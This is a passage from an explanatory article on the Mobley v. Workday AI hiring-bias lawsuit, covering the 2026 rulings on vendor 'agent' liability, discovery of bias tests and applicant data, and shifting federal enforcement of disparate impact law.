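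On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin rejected this argument. HR Dive reports that she thought the earlier ruling did not depend on deference. Workday had also argued that Congress's failed attempts to extend the statute to applicants suggested that it did not already cover them. Judge Lin noted that the Supreme Court has rejected similar arguments. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, supports the applicants.

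In the same order she dismissed the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, and gave the plaintiffs until 27 March to correct them. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on". That is fair, since the order decided only which claims could continue, not whether they were true.

Judge Lin let most of the corrected claims proceed on 22 June, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law can't cover people outside the state who apply for jobs outside it. Judge Lin held that it can, because the company allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also held that an agent is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, so the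 plaintiffs don't first have to prove that a particular employer broke it. A different California claim failed in 2024 because Mobley had not named any employer that discriminated against him.

The disability claim also went ahead. Jill Hughes alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery. If Ruth applied for another job after her dismissal, such a tool could lower her score because she spent four months out of work for treatment, even if her application never mentioned her illness. No judge has yet tested whether Workday's tools do anything like this, and the company says its technology "looks only at job qualifications".

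Judge Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. For the same reason she struck out a new theory that Workday is liable for using the tools in its own recruitment.

In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her reason, that an appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation". The Ninth Circuit may therefore not consider the question, or the agent theory, until much later, and the parties may have settled by then. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone.

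#### Who has the evidence

The plaintiffs can answer that only with figures like those in the warehouse example, showing how many people in each group applied and how many the software favoured. A discovery order of 29 May 2026 made such figures harder to get. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes three rulings by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler.

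The judge refused to order Workday to hand over its own bias tests. Lawyer-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done for legal advice, and the company had not given the data to a regulator. Workday did not give up the privilege by saying in a public fact sheet, outside the litigation, that it tests for bias.

Magistrate Judge Beeler also refused to order Workday to release its customers' applicant data, which it stores but doesn't own. Workday's contracts let it produce the data in response to a court order, and a year earlier Judge Lin had thought this exception would probably help the parties find people to notify. Beeler held that the exception did not give Workday control over the data, because the company has no right to obtain it on demand. Some customers had answered the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday.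 Beeler encouraged the parties to cooperate.

The plaintiffs won access to the reports Workday files with the government about the make-up of its own workforce. The judge thought these could help show what Workday knew about disparities, since it uses the same tools itself. The reports are likely to be more useful for the race and sex claims than for the age claims, because the standard annual report counts employees by race and sex but not by age.

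Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. Privilege has a reasonable purpose, since a company might not test at all if it expected the results to become evidence against it. But it would also let a vendor advertise its testing while nobody outside could check the results. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires employers to publish audits. If Workday cited its own tests at trial to prove that its tools are fair, it would probably have to disclose them.

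### Workday's reply and the objections to the agent theory

In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson denies the claims, saying that the company's tools make no hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Workday, a vendor, is arguing that a person made the decision, and that person works for its customer.

Workday's argument could succeed on the facts. A rejection at 1.50 a.m. is good evidence that no recruiter read the application, but it doesn't show that Workday's AI rejected it. The employer may have set the platform to reject anyone who answered "no" to a question about a required certificate. Judge Lin's orders treat such a rule as the employer's own, even when Workday's platform applies it. Workday will also want to show that recruiters often interview people rated a "low" match.

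Workday has sometimes made stronger claims for its product. Judge Lin quoted its website as promising to save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Chang suggests that plaintiffs use such marketing as evidence that recruiters follow the software. Marketing can exaggerate, so records of how often recruiters interviewed low-scoring candidates would be far better evidence.

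Chang defends the agent theory against the objection that an agent normally acts under someone's control. An employer can't inspect Workday's model or supervise it as it runs, so Workday could argue that it is an independent contractor. Chang replies that employers keep a right of control because they can switch features off, reconfigure them, audit results, overrule them or cancel the contract.

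That reply is only partly convincing. Any customer can cancel an email service, and Judge Lin said that an email provider is not an agent. The more an employer configures the software, the more the software resembles the spreadsheet in her other example. The stronger reason to treat Workday as an agent is that employers hand it the job of choosing who advances, so the plaintiffs need to prove that its tools do that job.

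Another objection is that liability would cripple companies that sell software as a service. Chang answers that staffing agencies have faced this kind of liability for decades, and that vendors and customers can divide the cost by contract. But a staffing agency doesn't usually screen applicants for thousands of employers with the same system, so one mistake by a large vendor could cost far more. Contracts might also push that cost onto small employers that can't test the product.

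Chang would hold the vendor of a tool that only makes recommendations liable if recruiters almost always follow its recommendations. He suggests that uncertainty about vendor liability helps explain why the applicants suing Eightfold relied on credit-reporting law instead.

Vendor liability would not excuse the employer. Judge Lin quoted a 1978 Supreme Court footnote saying that employers can't avoid their responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programmes to other companies. If the warehouse's screening tool rejects too many older applicants without justification, the warehouse has used an unlawful practice, whoever built the tool. Mobley chose not to sue any employers, but another applicant could.

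### Federal enforcement

The federal government supported Mobley at first but now opposes the legal theory behind his remaining claims. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief arguing that he had plausibly alleged that Workday was an agent. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the agency cited its own guidance on how disparate impact applies to hiring software. The agency removed that guidance from its website on 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump took office.

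The executive order of April 2025 set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts" and directed agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025, six months before its opinion against the EEOC's guidelines, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

These changes don't affect intentional discrimination, so federal agencies could still act against an employer that told its software to reject older people. The agencies are much less likely to help in a case like the warehouse's, where the software passed 30% of one group and 50% of another without being told to treat them differently. Private plaintiffs can still bring such cases, but without an agency investigation they have to obtain the figures themselves.

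Chang argues that losing the EEOC's guidance does not undermine the agent theory, because Judge Lin based it on the word "agent" in the statutes. He also points to the California regulations of October 2025, which count as an agent anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on its behalf, including through an automated system. He treats the agreement between Judge Lin, the California regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence for the theory, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the regulators finished their rules after her 2024 order and Mobley's lawyers were bound to rely on that order. Still, the regulations have legal force in California whatever happens to the federal theory. After the June ruling, applicants in other states may be able to use California's discrimination law against Workday, though probably not against a vendor that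 designs and runs its software elsewhere.
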